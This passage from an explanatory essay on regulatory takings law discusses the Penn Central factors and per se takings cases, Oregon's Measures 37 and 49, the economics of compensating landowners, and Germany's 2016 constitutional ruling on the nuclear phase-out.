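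The two sides also disagreed about *Miller v. Schoene*, the case of the cedars and the apple trees. Rehnquist put it among the cases about harmful uses of land, which the state can forbid without paying the owner. He pointed out that the tower would have harmed nobody and the company was losing money because "too good a job was done in designing and building" the station. Brennan answered that *Miller* and similar cases had never depended on whether the forbidden use was harmful. In his view, they allowed any reasonable restriction that served a policy with wide public benefits and applied to all similar property.

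Brennan's reading fits the biology of cedar rust better, but it removes the best justification for not paying the Millers. If the owner has done nothing harmful and the public benefits widely, fairness seems to favor paying him.

### The three factors

Brennan named three factors courts should consider when deciding whether a rule is a taking. He didn't say how much weight each should get, or whether an owner needs all three to win.

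**Economic impact** is how much the owner loses. Penn Central lost at least $2 million a year in rent, but the Court never worked out what share of the property's value this was. It relied on the station still being able to earn a reasonable return, and it treated the value of the development rights as offsetting some of the loss.

That subtraction can determine whether the city owes anything. Suppose the lost tower was worth $20 million and the development rights were worth $12 million (both numbers are invented). If the city has taken the airspace, the rights are partial compensation and the city still owes $8 million. But if a court counts the rights when it decides whether there was a taking, the company has lost only $8 million. The court may well think that too little for a taking, and then the city owes nothing. Brennan admitted that the rights might not have been full compensation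 if there had been a taking. Rehnquist wanted to send the case back to determine whether they were.

**Investment-backed expectations** are what the owner could reasonably count on when she put money into the property. Penn Central's best evidence was the original design, which had included a tower. Brennan thought the company's main expectation was to run a railroad station with offices and shops, as it and its predecessors had done for 65 years, and the law let it continue doing so. The company signed its lease with the developer five months after the designation, which probably weakened its case, although Brennan did not rely on this.

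An owner's expectations can help when a law applies retroactively. The Court struck down a federal law as it applied to a company that had left coal mining in 1965, because the law made the company pay for retired miners' lifetime health benefits, which nobody had expressly promised until after it left. But dealers in eagle-feather artifacts lost when Congress banned the sale of artifacts they already owned. According to FindLaw, the Court did not directly address the dealers' expectations, and noted instead that they could still put the artifacts in a museum and charge admission.

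**The character of the government's action** means how the government interferes with property. Brennan thought courts should find a taking more readily when the government physically invades property than when it adjusts "the benefits and burdens of economic life to promote the common good". He gave the example of a chicken farm ruined by low-flying military planes. The government had to pay the farmer because it was using his airspace as a flight path, whereas New York had only stopped Penn Central from using its own airspace. Rehnquist thought the character of the action favored the company, because the city had ordered it to maintain a monument at its own expense for others to enjoy.

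As Brennan saw the facts, all three factors favored the city, so the case gives little guidance on what to do when they conflict. If a sensible zoning plan cuts the value of a recent buyer's property by 70%, the court must decide for itself which factor matters most.

### Cases where courts skip the factors

The Court has since carved out several situations in which the owner wins without any weighing, which lawyers call per se or categorical takings.

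A permanent physical occupation is the clearest case of a taking. Jean Loretto owned an apartment building in Manhattan with cable television equipment attached to it, and a New York law stopped her from removing the equipment. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter Manhattan CATV Corp.* (1982), the Court held that this was a taking no matter how useful the law was, even though the equipment was tiny and did almost no economic harm. But the Court left the amount of compensation to the state courts, and the state had set the usual payment to landlords at $1.

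Total loss of economic use is another. David Lucas paid $975,000 in 1986 for two beachfront lots in South Carolina, where he planned to build houses. Two years later, to protect the shoreline, the state banned building there, and a trial court found that the ban made the lots worthless. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Court held that a rule that removes all economically beneficial use of land is a taking, whatever its purpose.

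There is an exception for uses that the state's existing property or nuisance law already prohibited, because the owner never had a right to them. The Court's example was a nuclear plant that turns out to stand on an earthquake fault. The state could order the plant removed without compensating the owner, even if this destroyed the land's only productive use.

Under this rule, an owner whose land loses all its value gets full payment, while an owner whose land loses 95% of its value must rely on the *Penn Central* factors and may get nothing. The majority in *Lucas* accepted that this would sometimes happen. It replied that takings law already produced all-or-nothing results, since an owner whose land lies under a new highway gets paid in full, while an owner whose land the highway makes worthless may get nothing.

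The most recent addition concerns rules that let other people onto private land. Cedar Point Nursery, a strawberry grower, challenged a California rule that let union organizers onto farms. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Court held, six to three, that the state had taken the growers' right to keep people out, and that the limits on how long and how often organizers could visit affected only how much the state owed. The dissenters thought the rule only regulated temporary access to the farms, so courts should weigh it under *Penn Central*.

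The majority made exceptions that protect ordinary government inspections. A state may still require safety inspections as a condition of a license, for example, and officials may enter where long-standing property law allows it. A single trespass isn't a taking either, although the owner may be able to sue for the damage.

### Whether a rule is wise and whether the owner should be paid

For 25 years, under a 1980 decision, the Court also treated a land-use rule as a taking if it did not "substantially advance" a legitimate public interest. An owner could therefore demand compensation by showing that a rule didn't work, which confused the question of whether the rule was effective with the question of whether it took property.

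Hawaii capped the rent that oil companies could charge dealers who leased their gas stations, hoping to keep gasoline prices down. Chevron argued that the cap would not do this. After hearing economists from both sides, a trial judge agreed with Chevron's and held that the cap was therefore a taking. In *Lingle v. Chevron U.S.A. Inc.* (2005), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected this approach. Justice O'Connor explained that whether a rule is a taking depends on how heavy its burden is, what kind of burden it is and who bears it. Whether the rule achieves its goal is a separate question that belongs under the due process clause.

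Two simple cases illustrate her distinction. A pointless rule about the color of mailboxes may cost each owner ten dollars, while an excellent flood-control plan may ruin one farmer. The farmer has a much better claim to compensation, even though the plan is the better law. If a rule serves no public purpose, a court should strike it down rather than let the government keep it by paying.

By the same reasoning, the government can't avoid payment by proving that its rule is a good one. Justice Stone showed in *Miller* that saving the apples made sense, but that didn't settle whether the government should pay the Millers.

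### What is the loss a fraction of?

To decide how serious an owner's loss is, or whether she has lost everything, a court must compare what she lost with what she had. Lawyers call this the denominator problem because what she had is the bottom number of the fraction.

Suppose a marshy acre is worth $100,000 as a building site and a new rule forbids building there, leaving it worthless. One owner has only that acre. Another has an identical marshy acre and nine dry acres next to it worth $100,000 each.

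| | Value before the rule | Loss | Share lost | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of one acre | $100,000 | $100,000 | 100% | Payment under *Lucas* |
| Owner of ten acres | $1,000,000 | $100,000 | 10% | *Penn Central* factors, probably no payment |

Both owners have lost $100,000 to the same rule. If courts always counted each acre separately, the second owner would get paid too, but nearly every rule could then become a total taking of something. A height limit would take all the air above the limit, and a rule requiring a front yard would take every use of that land except as a yard. If courts instead always counted everything an owner has, rich owners would almost never have a claim.

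Brandeis had raised this problem in *Mahon*, when he argued that an owner should not gain rights against the public by dividing his land into surface and coal. In *Penn Central* the answer probably decided the case. Measured against the airspace over the station alone, the company's loss was close to 100%. The U.S. Supreme Court instead measured it against the "parcel as a whole", meaning the station's city block. New York's highest court had been willing to also count some of the income from the company's nearby hotels and office buildings, which would have made the loss look even smaller.

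The Court tried to give more guidance in *Murr v. Wisconsin* (2017). A family owned two small adjoining lots and wanted to sell one so they could build on the other. Under state and local rules, the lots had effectively merged when they came under common ownership, so the family could not sell or develop them separately. If each lot counted separately, the family could argue that the rules had made one of them useless. The Court treated the lots as one property and found no taking. According to FindLaw, courts should now consider how state and local law treats the land, the land's physical features, and how the rule affects its prospective value.

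Chief Justice Roberts dissented because he thought courts should normally use the lot boundaries set by state law. His approach is more predictable, but an owner could exploit it by splitting off the part of her land that a rule is about to restrict. The majority's approach makes that harder. Its weakness is that the government helps write the law that determines the denominator, and a larger denominator makes the government less likely to owe compensation.

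Temporary bans raise the same difficulty. Planners around Lake Tahoe stopped nearly all building on some land for almost three years, and the owners had no economic use of it meanwhile. In 2002 the Court refused to treat the ban as a total taking, reasoning that the land would recover its value when the ban ended. It told lower courts to use the *Penn Central* factors instead.

### How often owners win

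Owners usually lose under the *Penn Central* test. In *State courts struggle to apply Penn Central test to regulatory takings*, Blevins (2025) reviewed 235 state court claims decided under the test's factors and found that owners won 28 (11.9%) after any appeals. Blevins writes for the Pacific Legal Foundation, which represents property owners in such cases, and he believes the test is badly flawed.

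A rate of 12% doesn't prove that courts are unfair to owners, because judges could be correctly rejecting bad claims rather than ignoring good ones. Disputes that reach a final ruling are not a random sample of all disputes. A city with a weak case may settle or grant an exception, which would remove some of the best claims from the count. Many owners may also bring hopeless claims, since losing even a small part of a valuable property can be worth a lawsuit.

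In the survey, about a third of the trial court decisions considered fewer than three factors, as did more than half of the appeals court decisions. So the courts often didn't do the weighing that is supposed to justify a flexible test.

No owner in the sample won a case in which the court relied only on economic impact. This may simply be because a judge who finds that the loss is small has little reason to consider the other factors. Courts that ruled for owners were more likely to rely on the character of the government's action, and several stressed that the owner bore a much heavier burden than other owners did. That reasoning is close to the equal-burdens reading of *Armstrong*, and it suggests that Rehnquist's complaint about Grand Central has gained some acceptance in the state courts.

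Blevins also found that state courts often reject claims because a rule serves a legitimate purpose, which is hard to reconcile with *Lingle*. He argues that courts assume a buyer should have expected the rules to get stricter, but never accept that she could reasonably have expected them to be relaxed.

Several recent decisions reported in the *Penn Central* entries of the law blog inversecondemnation fit this pattern. In April 2026 the Ohio Supreme Court rejected a claim by a company whose injection wells the state had temporarily shut down after earthquakes. The court held that the company had no investment-backed expectation of running the wells, because it worked in a heavily regulated business and knew when it bought the land that more regulation might come. In January 2026 a federal appeals court held that the city of Worthington, Ohio, had not committed a taking when it refused to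 allow homes and shops on a vacant parcel zoned only for uses such as parks, hospitals and churches.

In July 2025, the Minnesota Supreme Court held that a Minneapolis ordinance was not a taking. The ordinance barred landlords from turning away applicants because they were on public assistance. *Cedar Point* might have seemed to help the landlords, since the city was limiting their right to choose whom to let in.

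The Ohio earthquake decision is easy to defend on its facts, because few people would expect to keep a well running if it might be causing earthquakes. Its reasoning about expectations is more worrying, because if heavy regulation means that owners can't expect to be free of more regulation, a state improves its legal position with every rule it adds. The Supreme Court recognized a similar danger in *Palazzolo v. Rhode Island* (2001), when it held that buying land after a rule is in force does not automatically bar a claim. Otherwise, it wrote, a state could put "an expiration date on the Takings Clause". But it did not settle how much the buyer's knowledge of the rule should count.

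### Flexible standards and firm rules

Justice O'Connor argued for flexibility in the same decision, warning that judges must resist the temptation to adopt "what amount to per se rules" and should weigh all the relevant circumstances. Governments affect property in so many ways that any simple rule will sometimes give the wrong result. The cable box on Loretto's building was a taking even though it cost her next to nothing, while the landmark law cost Penn Central millions of dollars and was not a taking. If the clause is meant to share public burdens fairly, a test that ignores the size of the burden will often fail to do that.

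A flexible test also lets judges consider factors Michelman thought important, such as whether the owner is likely to benefit from similar rules in the long run. For example, a homeowner who can't build a third story gets more light because her neighbors can't build one either. A firm rule about height limits would have to ignore this benefit or include so many conditions that it would hardly be firm.

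Those who want firmer rules reply that nobody knows what the *Penn Central* test requires. Justice Thomas has called it a "standardless standard". An owner can't tell whether she has a claim worth bringing, and two judges may reach opposite results on the same facts. The uncertainty also weakens the argument that payment deters overreach, because a council can compare a rule's benefits with its costs only if it knows roughly what it will owe. If it expects to lose one such claim in eight, it will count a $1 million loss to an owner as a cost of about $125,000.

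*Per Se Non-Takings* argues that many lawyers are wrong to see this as a dispute between supporters of property rights, who want rules, and supporters of government, who want standards. It collects many situations in which courts deny compensation as automatically as they granted it to Loretto. Examples include taxes, civil and criminal forfeiture, the public's rights over navigable water and, in some places, the right of relatives to visit graves on private land. Judges reject these claims because of the category they fall into, without asking how much the owners lost or what they expected.

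Carlos Pena might well have won under the *Penn Central* factors, since the police physically invaded his shop and he had no reason to expect it. The Ninth Circuit never weighed those facts because it applied a firm rule for necessary police action.

Firm rules also tend to soften as courts apply them. *Loretto* covered permanent occupations, but five years later the Court treated a public right to walk along a private beach as permanent, although no single walker would stay. Under the same line of cases, a city may demand such access in return for a building permit if the demand is related to the project's effects and roughly proportional to them. A judge can't decide what is roughly proportional without weighing the circumstances. *Lucas* has the same problem, because a court can't tell whether an owner has lost everything until it decides which property to measure the loss against, and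 under *Murr* it decides that by weighing a list of factors.

The Court has also changed its method several times. *Per Se Non-Takings* divides the years since 1960 into four periods. The Court moved toward standards until 1978, toward rules until about 2000, back toward standards for most of the next decade, and toward rules again since 2010. An owner who bought land in 1985 and still holds it has lived through three of these periods and would have had some difficulty planning around either kind of test.

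Firm rules probably work best where the triggering fact is easy to observe and closely tied to what makes the loss unfair. Taking someone's house for a road meets both conditions, because anyone can see that it happened and the owner nearly always loses far more than her neighbors. Attaching a cable box is just as easy to see but is a poor sign of unfairness. A severe loss that falls on one owner is a much better sign, but courts have to measure it, and they still do so mainly through the *Penn Central* factors.

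## Oregon's Measure 37: what a government does when it must pay for every loss

Despite Holmes's warning about paying for every loss, some American states have promised to pay for many more losses than the federal takings clause covers. Oregon went furthest. In 2004 its voters required governments either to compensate owners when a land-use rule lowered the value of their property or to stop applying the rule to them.

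### "Taken or damaged"

The first wave of broader promises of compensation came in the nineteenth century and concerned public works. When a city raised or lowered a street to make way for a railroad, the houses beside it could be "left in midair or buried by mountains of dirt", a phrase from Maureen Brady's work quoted by the law review site Jotwell. The owners usually got nothing, because the city had neither occupied nor acquired their land.

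Illinois responded in 1870 with a constitution under which private property "shall not be taken or damaged for public use without just compensation". Many other states copied the wording or adopted a version from Pennsylvania. At first courts gave real effect to the added word "damaged". In *Chicago v. Taylor* (1888), the U.S. Supreme Court read the Illinois clause broadly, allowing compensation even when the city had not physically invaded the owner's land.

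The broad reading of the damagings clauses didn't last. Brady (2018), in *The Damagings Clauses*, describes how state judges added limits until the clauses mainly covered physical invasions that would already be takings under most federal precedents. The drafters had in mind owners whose houses a public project ruined without touching them, but those owners often have no claim under either a takings or a damagings clause. The word "damaged" can still matter, as it did when Vicki Baker won her case under the Texas Constitution.

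Brady wants courts to revive the clauses. She points out that judges already order payment for some regulations, which are a larger category with less historical support, and that they sometimes stretch ordinary takings law to help owners harmed by public works. It seems odd to pay an owner who is forbidden to build on a beach but not one whose front door now opens onto a wall of earth. Some judges have shown interest. At a hearing in 2017, a justice of Virginia's Supreme Court called the added word "a huge conceptual difference".

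### Fiscal illusion

The damage clauses grew out of a sense of unfairness. Modern campaigns for wider compensation also rely on an argument about incentives. A council that bans building along a river can see what the public gains, but the landowners' losses don't appear in its accounts. Economists call the tendency to ignore such costs fiscal illusion.

Suppose the ban is worth $2 million to the public and costs the landowners $5 million. A council that owes nothing may adopt it, although it does $3 million more harm than good. A council that must pay the $5 million will probably drop the idea. If the ban were worth $8 million, the council could pay the owners and the public would still gain $3 million. So a duty to pay should stop rules that do more harm than good and leave the others in place. Fischel predicted this in 1995, writing that a government facing damages can keep a rule "if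 it values it above the market price".

Whether the prediction holds depends on what motivates officials. In *Takings*, a survey of the economic literature, Miceli and Segerson (1998) contrast two kinds of government. One kind, which economists call Pigouvian after Arthur Pigou, acts only when the total gains exceed the total losses, so it considers losses even when it doesn't have to pay for them. The other kind responds to financial incentives as a business would, and ignores the value of land it can take without paying. Miceli and Segerson think the second kind is more realistic. If they are right, the case for making governments pay is strong.

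### What Measure 37 required

Oregon has had strict statewide planning since the 1970s. Each city has an urban growth boundary, and the rules reserve most private land outside these boundaries for farming and forestry. A 1994 rule allowed owners of good farmland to build a house on it only if the farm had been bringing in at least $80,000 a year. The rule stopped Eugene and Barbara Prete from building a home on the 20 acres they had bought in 1990 for their retirement.

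Dorothy English, a 92-year-old widow, was the public face of the campaign for Measure 37. She and her husband had bought land near Portland in 1953, hoping to give some of it to their children and sell the rest to pay for retirement. The county later zoned it as commercial forest. Opponents of the measure raised more than twice as much money as its supporters, but it passed by 61% to 39% and lost in only one of Oregon's 36 counties.

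According to *The Track Record on Takings Legislation* (Echeverria and Hansen-Young, 2008), an owner could file a claim if a rule restricted the use of her land and reduced its market value by any amount, as long as she or a family member had acquired the land before the rule took effect. This let thousands of people challenge rules that were thirty years old. An owner could demand millions of dollars in a one-page letter without an appraisal. The government then had 180 days to pay or waive the rule. If it did neither, she could sue for the money and her legal fees. The measure exempted rules that prohibited nuisances, protected health and safety, were required by federal law, or restricted pornography and nude dancing.

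Owners could seek payment for some older rules that a waiver wouldn't lift. Suppose a man bought a farm in 1960, the state restricted building in 1975, and his daughter inherited the farm in 1985. She could ask for payment because her family had owned the land before the rule. But a waiver restored only the uses allowed when she herself acquired the land, so as the measure was worded, it would have left the 1975 rule in place.

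The payment was supposed to equal the drop in market value that the rule had caused, as of the date of the demand. This sounds simple, but the answer depends heavily on what one compares. Imagine a rule that forbids houses on 100 neighboring plots, each worth $100,000 as farmland. If one owner alone gets an exemption, her plot might sell for $300,000, because the buyer could build a house surrounded by fields that nobody else may build on. If the rule had never existed, all 100 owners could sell to builders, and each plot might fetch only $140,000. On the first comparison she has lost $200,000, and on the second $40,000. (The numbers are invented.)

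The second comparison measures what the rule cost her more fairly, since the first counts a benefit that exists only because the rule still binds her neighbors. Economists and lawyers argued about the method for as long as the measure was in effect, and Echeverria and Hansen-Young believe most awards would have been windfalls.

Supporters of Measure 37 said Oregon's planning laws cost owners $5.4 billion a year. The economists William Jaeger and Andrew Plantinga found no evidence that the laws had lowered property values overall, according to the environmental magazine Grist. Their finding is a good reason to distrust the $5.4 billion figure, but some owners could still have lost, because the average can stay level while one owner loses the right to build and another gains a protected view.

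### Thousands of waivers and almost no payments

Researchers at Portland State University kept a database of the claims, and Echeverria and Hansen-Young used it to give totals for November 2007, when new claims stopped. OPB (2022), Oregon's public broadcaster, reported the later court award.

| | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 7,717 | November 2007 |
| Land covered | About 800,000 acres | November 2007 |
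| Compensation demanded | About $20 billion | November 2007 |
| Final orders by the state | 3,237, mostly waivers | December 2007 |
| Paid by agreement | $180,000, to one couple | 2007 |
| Paid under a court order | $1.15 million, to one estate | Ordered in 2010 |

Governments issued thousands of waivers, but nobody has an exact count because cities and counties issued them as well as the state. The $20 billion is what owners asked for, not an estimate of what they had lost. The database was also incomplete. *What is Driving Measure 37 Claims in Oregon?* (Martin, Merrick and colleagues, 2007) had a dollar figure for only 67% of the claims it covered. Even so, owners demanded about $15,000 for every dollar that governments paid, excluding legal fees.

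Many of the claimants did resemble Dorothy English. Of the claims for which Martin and colleagues knew how many lots the owner wanted, 40% were for one to three. But just over 1% of claims, each for more than 1,000 acres, accounted for a third of all the land claimed. The Stimson Lumber Company, which had given $30,000 to the campaign, asked for about $269 million in compensation for restrictions on 47,000 acres. Other claimants wanted billboards, shopping centers and, according to Metropolis' *Whose Property Rights?*, a pumice mine in a national volcanic monument.

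Governor Ted Kulongoski had said at the start that the state would find a way to pay and keep its rules. The League of Oregon Cities had predicted $3.8 billion in payments. Instead, governments waived the rules in nearly every valid case, mainly because they had no money to pay the claims. The measure created no fund, and no insurer would cover the claims. Officials had to produce their own valuation within 180 days. A county that paid one farmer would also have to explain why the next got only a waiver, and could expect more claims once people heard it was paying.

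The small city of Prineville was the only government that chose to pay. Grover and Edith Palin owned land on a cliff edge above the city and wanted to build a house there, but residents objected to having a roof on their skyline. The city offered the Palins $48,000, roughly what they had asked for. They turned it down and filed a new claim for $1.5 million or permission to build a diner and a hotel or condominiums. The city eventually paid them $180,000. It could afford to because of an unusual circumstance. The public already owned most of the cliff edge, so few other owners could make the same demand. The case also shows that an owner can raise the price by proposing a more objectionable development.

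A waiver often disappointed the owner too. It lifted only the rule she had challenged, so she might still need water, sewers and permits. The state's attorney general also took the view that a waiver did not pass to a buyer, which made it hard to sell building plots. Dennis and Ellen VonWald, a retired couple who hoped to sell eight or nine home sites, still did not know whether they could when LAist reported on them. Echeverria and Hansen-Young estimate that, by the time voters changed the law, owners had turned at most a few hundred claims into buildings or secure rights to build.

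### The neighbors' losses

Waivers cost governments nothing, but they could harm the neighbors. Suppose a farmer bought land in 1985 inside a zone reserved for farming, and her neighbor, who bought in 1965, gets a waiver and builds forty houses. The new residents complain when she sprays her crops or harvests at night, and her land may become less useful as a farm. She can't subdivide it herself, because she bought after the rules took effect. Martin and colleagues wrote that Oregon had replaced land zones with "time zones", since what owners could build now depended on when they had bought their land.

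The farmer seems to have about as good a claim to fair treatment as her neighbor. Both bought under one set of rules and lost when the government changed them. Measure 37 compensated only the neighbor, because it covered losses from imposing a rule but not from lifting one. Neighbors sent the state more than 85,000 letters about claims. Portland, Eugene and Wilsonville passed ordinances that let neighbors sue a successful claimant, although apparently nobody won such a case.

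This also makes the measure a flawed cure for fiscal illusion. In the riverbank example, the council pays only if it adopts the ban, which works because doing nothing leaves everyone where they were. Oregon's rules had been in place for decades, and people had planned around them. A county would have had to pay to keep a rule but could lift it for free, leaving the neighbors to bear the loss. It could therefore overlook the harm done by its waivers as easily as it had once overlooked the harm done by its rules.

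### Measure 49

Public opinion quickly turned against Measure 37. In an October 2006 poll, 48% of voters said they would now vote against it and 29% said they would vote for it. Among those who had heard a lot about the measure, 62% thought it was a mistake. Many voters had apparently thought they were helping people like English build a few houses. The legislature wrote a replacement, Measure 49, and voters approved it in November 2007 by 61% to 39%, the same margin as for the original.

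Measure 49 treats old and new rules differently. For rules from before 2007, it canceled the waivers and instead offered people with valid claims home sites, up to three in most cases, according to the Oregon Department of Land Conservation and Development. Owners of less valuable farm or forest land could have up to ten if they proved that the rule had lowered their property's value. The measure offered nothing for claims involving shops, mines or billboards. By 2022 the state had authorized more than 6,000 homes, OPB reported, although owners had not built many of them.

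For later rules, governments must still pay or waive the rule, but only if it restricts housing, farming or forestry. The loss is now the fall in the property's value between one year before the rule and one year after it, plus interest. This avoids paying owners for the special value of an exemption, but it also counts price changes that the rule didn't cause. If a rule takes 10% off a property's value while the market rises by 15%, the owner appears to have lost nothing. In a falling market, a harmless rule may appear to have cost her a great deal.

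English claimed $1.15 million in December 2004 because she could not divide her remaining 20 acres into eight home sites. She won a judgment against Multnomah County before Measure 49 replaced most of the law it was based on. She died in 2008, at 95. The Oregon Supreme Court, in an opinion by Justice Balmer, had to decide what that judgment was still worth. It ordered the county to pay her estate in 2010, and her lawyers received about the same amount.

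### What the two sides concluded

Supporters saw Measure 37 as a success for owners who had waited decades for relief. The libertarian Reason Foundation thought it offered a new way to set clear limits on regulation. A supporter could also argue that if a county waived its farmland rules rather than pay to keep them, perhaps the rules were never worth what they cost the owners.

That would follow if the counties had faced a fair price and could have raised the money. But the demands were unchecked and probably inflated, and no county could have collected anything from the future residents who would benefit from preserved farmland. Officials waived nearly all the rules, good and bad alike, so Oregon's experience gives little reason to think that the waived rules were the bad ones.

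Echeverria and Hansen-Young concluded that such laws get rid of regulation without compensating anyone. One might expect Echeverria to dislike the measure, since he had been general counsel of the National Audubon Society, a conservation group, but the record in other states is similar. A 1995 Florida law lets owners claim payment when a rule places an "inordinate" burden on their land. When the city of Bartow refused a 272-acre housing development, the developer claimed $9.34 million under this law, and the city's attorney warned that the city might lose. The council then approved a modified version of the development, three votes to two. In *Pay or Waive*, Grout, Plantinga and Jaeger (2014) reviewed the laws of six states and found that these laws seem mainly to discourage local governments from regulating, rather than to help owners whom a rule has treated unfairly.

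### Votes and budgets

Echeverria and Hansen-Young connect these results with a theoretical objection by the law professor Daryl Levinson. In *Making Government Pay* (2000), Levinson argued that officials respond to votes rather than dollars. A factory owner who must pay $1,000 for the pollution he causes will stop polluting unless it earns him more than $1,000. A mayor doesn't pay compensation out of her own pocket or keep what the city saves by avoiding it. Compensation matters to her only as far as it affects her chances of staying in office, and that effect may be much larger or smaller than the sum suggests. Voters may hardly notice a cost spread over many taxpayers, but they may vote her out if paying it closes a library.

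Oregon's experience fits only part of the deterrence argument. Officials clearly cared about their budgets, since the threat of having to pay changed what almost all of them did. But they didn't compare costs with benefits, as the argument says they should. Levinson's view helps explain why. A large payment would have meant immediate cuts that voters could see, while the harm from losing farmland would have been spread over many people and many years. Voters did eventually notice the waivers, but only after a few years and a great deal of newspaper coverage.

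A government's size may also matter, since a small town with a tight budget can't absorb a million-dollar award as easily as Congress can. Lee notes in *Uncompensated Takings* that local governments may be more sensitive to compensation costs than state and federal ones, although there is also evidence that governments in general respond more to politics than to money. The law professor Christopher Serkin argues for similar reasons that courts should apply the takings clause differently to local governments.

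Oregon's experience shows that a duty to pay can influence officials too much as well as too little, depending on where the money comes from and what they can do instead of paying. It doesn't follow that governments should pay nothing.

### Paying owners to build too much

Compensation also changes what owners do. The economists Lawrence Blume, Daniel Rubinfeld and Perry Shapiro showed in 1984 that full payment can create moral hazard by encouraging people to build things that the government will soon knock down.

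To illustrate the problem, Lee imagines an owner who can spend $4,000 on an improvement that would be worth $5,000 to her. There is a 50% chance that the government will take her land for an airport as soon as she finishes, which would make the improvement useless.

| | Land not taken | Land taken | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | $1,000 gain | $4,000 loss | $1,500 loss |
| Owner, if the government pays nothing | $1,000 gain | $4,000 loss | $1,500 loss |
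| Owner, if the government pays in full | $1,000 gain | $1,000 gain | $1,000 gain |

Without compensation, the owner faces the same odds as society and sensibly doesn't build. Full compensation guarantees her $5,000 whatever happens, so she builds, even though society loses $1,500 on average.

But a 50% chance is very high. In this example, the improvement is worth building as long as the chance of a taking is below 20%. If the chance is 1%, the expected gain is $950, and an owner with full compensation makes the choice that is best for society. Miceli and Segerson think the chance that the government will physically take any given property is close to zero for most owners. The problem is real for someone building in the path of a planned highway, but few people are in that position.

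Economists have also suggested ways to pay owners without encouraging waste. Owners overbuild because the payment rises with what they spend, so a fixed payment would prevent this. Paying nothing is one kind of fixed payment, which is how the 1984 result became an argument against compensation. The government could instead pay what the land would be worth with a sensible amount of building on it. In Lee's example, it would pay for the land but not the improvement, so the owner would have no reason to build and the government would still face a substantial bill. It would be difficult for a court to decide how much building was sensible, but courts make similar judgments when they decide whether a driver took reasonable care.

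### Private insurance

Some scholars take the more radical view that compensation is insurance the government sells to landowners through taxes, and that private companies should sell it instead. An insurer would charge more for a risky improvement. In the airport example, a fair premium would be $2,500, half of the $5,000 payout. Building would then cost the owner $6,500 for a return of $5,000, so she wouldn't build. Supporters also expect private companies to have lower administrative costs, and they point out that people who own no land would no longer pay taxes to protect those who do.

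This plan would seem to let governments take land without paying and bring back fiscal illusion. Its supporters could answer that insurance companies would lobby hard against wasteful takings because each one would cost them money, and Lee thinks this answer has some force. His main economic reply is that the waste caused by government compensation is probably negligible, and that defenders of the insurance plan have made little effort to measure it. He thinks government compensation may even be more efficient. His argument from relational justice doesn't depend on the size of the waste.

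Private insurance might also be hard to sustain, because people who had heard that a road was coming would be the keenest to buy it. Insurers would have to raise their prices to cover them, and owners who faced little risk would then drop out. Economists call this adverse selection, and Miceli and Segerson mention it as a reason the public might have to provide the insurance.

### What owners do when they expect no payment

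In the 1984 model, nothing an owner does affects her chance of losing the land. In practice, governments may prefer to take empty land because it is cheaper. An owner who expects no compensation then has a reason to build quickly, so that the government will take someone else's land instead. Miceli showed in 1991 that such an owner will also build too much, so refusing to pay can cause the same waste as paying in full.

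This matters more for regulation than for roads. Few owners ever lose land to a highway, but zoning and environmental rules are common, and an owner can sometimes anticipate a restriction and act before it applies. The economists Dean Lueck and Jeffrey Michael (2003) found evidence of this in North Carolina's pine forests. The red-cockaded woodpecker, an endangered bird, nests in old pines. Under the federal Endangered Species Act, a landowner whose trees attract it may have to stop logging around them, usually without payment. An owner can avoid this by cutting the trees before they are old enough for the bird to use.

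Lueck and Michael studied more than 1,000 forest plots between 1984 and 1990. The closer a plot was to known woodpeckers, the more likely its owner was to cut the timber, and the younger the trees were when cut. Woodpeckers don't settle at random, so plots near them could differ in other ways. But they live among old pines, where one would expect owners to cut later than others. Owners' fear of being restricted without compensation is a more convincing explanation.

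A law meant to protect woodpeckers gave some owners a reason to destroy the forest the birds needed. Paying owners for timber they were forbidden to cut would remove much of that reason. Some might then let their pines grow old in the hope of being paid, which would help the woodpeckers because they need old pines.

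## Germany's nuclear phase-out: partial payment for a lawful rule

Measure 37 made Oregon's governments choose between paying an owner's whole loss and giving up the rule. German constitutional law also lets the state keep a rule and pay for only part of the harm it does. Germany did this when it closed its nuclear power plants, after ten years of argument over which of the owners' losses to compensate.

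### Article 14

Article 14 of Germany's constitution, the *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany*, guarantees property but leaves parliament to define its "content and limits". Under the article, property entails obligations, and its use should also serve the public good. The state may expropriate property only for the public good and must pay compensation. The owner may get less than market value because the amount has to balance the public's interests against the owner's.

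Laws that only define the content and limits of property normally require no payment. But they must be proportionate, which means the burden on owners must not be excessive compared with what the public gains. If a worthwhile law would burden some owners too heavily, parliament can soften it with exemptions or a transition period. If that isn't enough, it can grant them an adjustment payment (*Ausgleich*), which may be less than their full loss.

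German courts treat compensation as a last resort. An owner harmed by a disproportionate law has to challenge the law itself and can't accept it and then ask for payment. American owners, by contrast, can usually sue for money but can't stop the project.

### Allowances granted and withdrawn

Germany first decided to phase out nuclear power in 2002, under a deal between the government and the power companies. The law gave each plant an allowance, a fixed amount of electricity that it could still produce, based on an operating life of 32 years. It set no closing dates. Companies could transfer unused allowances, generally from older plants to newer ones. The allowances were meant to let the companies recover their investments and make a reasonable profit.

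One company, RWE, also received a large allowance in exchange for dropping a legal claim against the state of Rhineland-Palatinate. The allowance was for a plant at Mülheim-Kärlich that had already closed permanently, so RWE could use the allowance only by transferring it to other plants.

In 2010 a new government decided that Germany needed nuclear power for longer. Parliament granted extra allowances worth about twelve more years of production per plant, and the law took effect that December. Three months later, a tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima plant in Japan. The German environment ministry announced a moratorium on March 16, 2011, and by August parliament had canceled the extra allowances and set a closing date for every plant. Some had to stop immediately, and the last by the end of 2022.

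Subsidiaries of E.ON, RWE and Sweden's state-owned Vattenfall complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that this amounted to expropriation. The news service Clean Energy Wire, citing the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, put the companies' claims at about €19 billion.

### Why it was not an expropriation

In its *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016*, the Federal Constitutional Court upheld most of the 2011 law. It held that an expropriation requires the state to take a property right from its owner and acquire it for itself or someone else. Germany had restricted how the companies could use their reactors, but nobody had acquired the reactors or the right to run them, so the law was not an expropriation.

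The court's earlier decisions had been inconsistent about whether a measure counts as an expropriation only if the state acquires something. One of its main reasons for requiring this was that the state often removes property because it is harmful or the owner should never have had it, as when it confiscates the proceeds of crime or bans the import of certain breeds of dog. If these were expropriations, the state would have to pay for things it only wants to get rid of.

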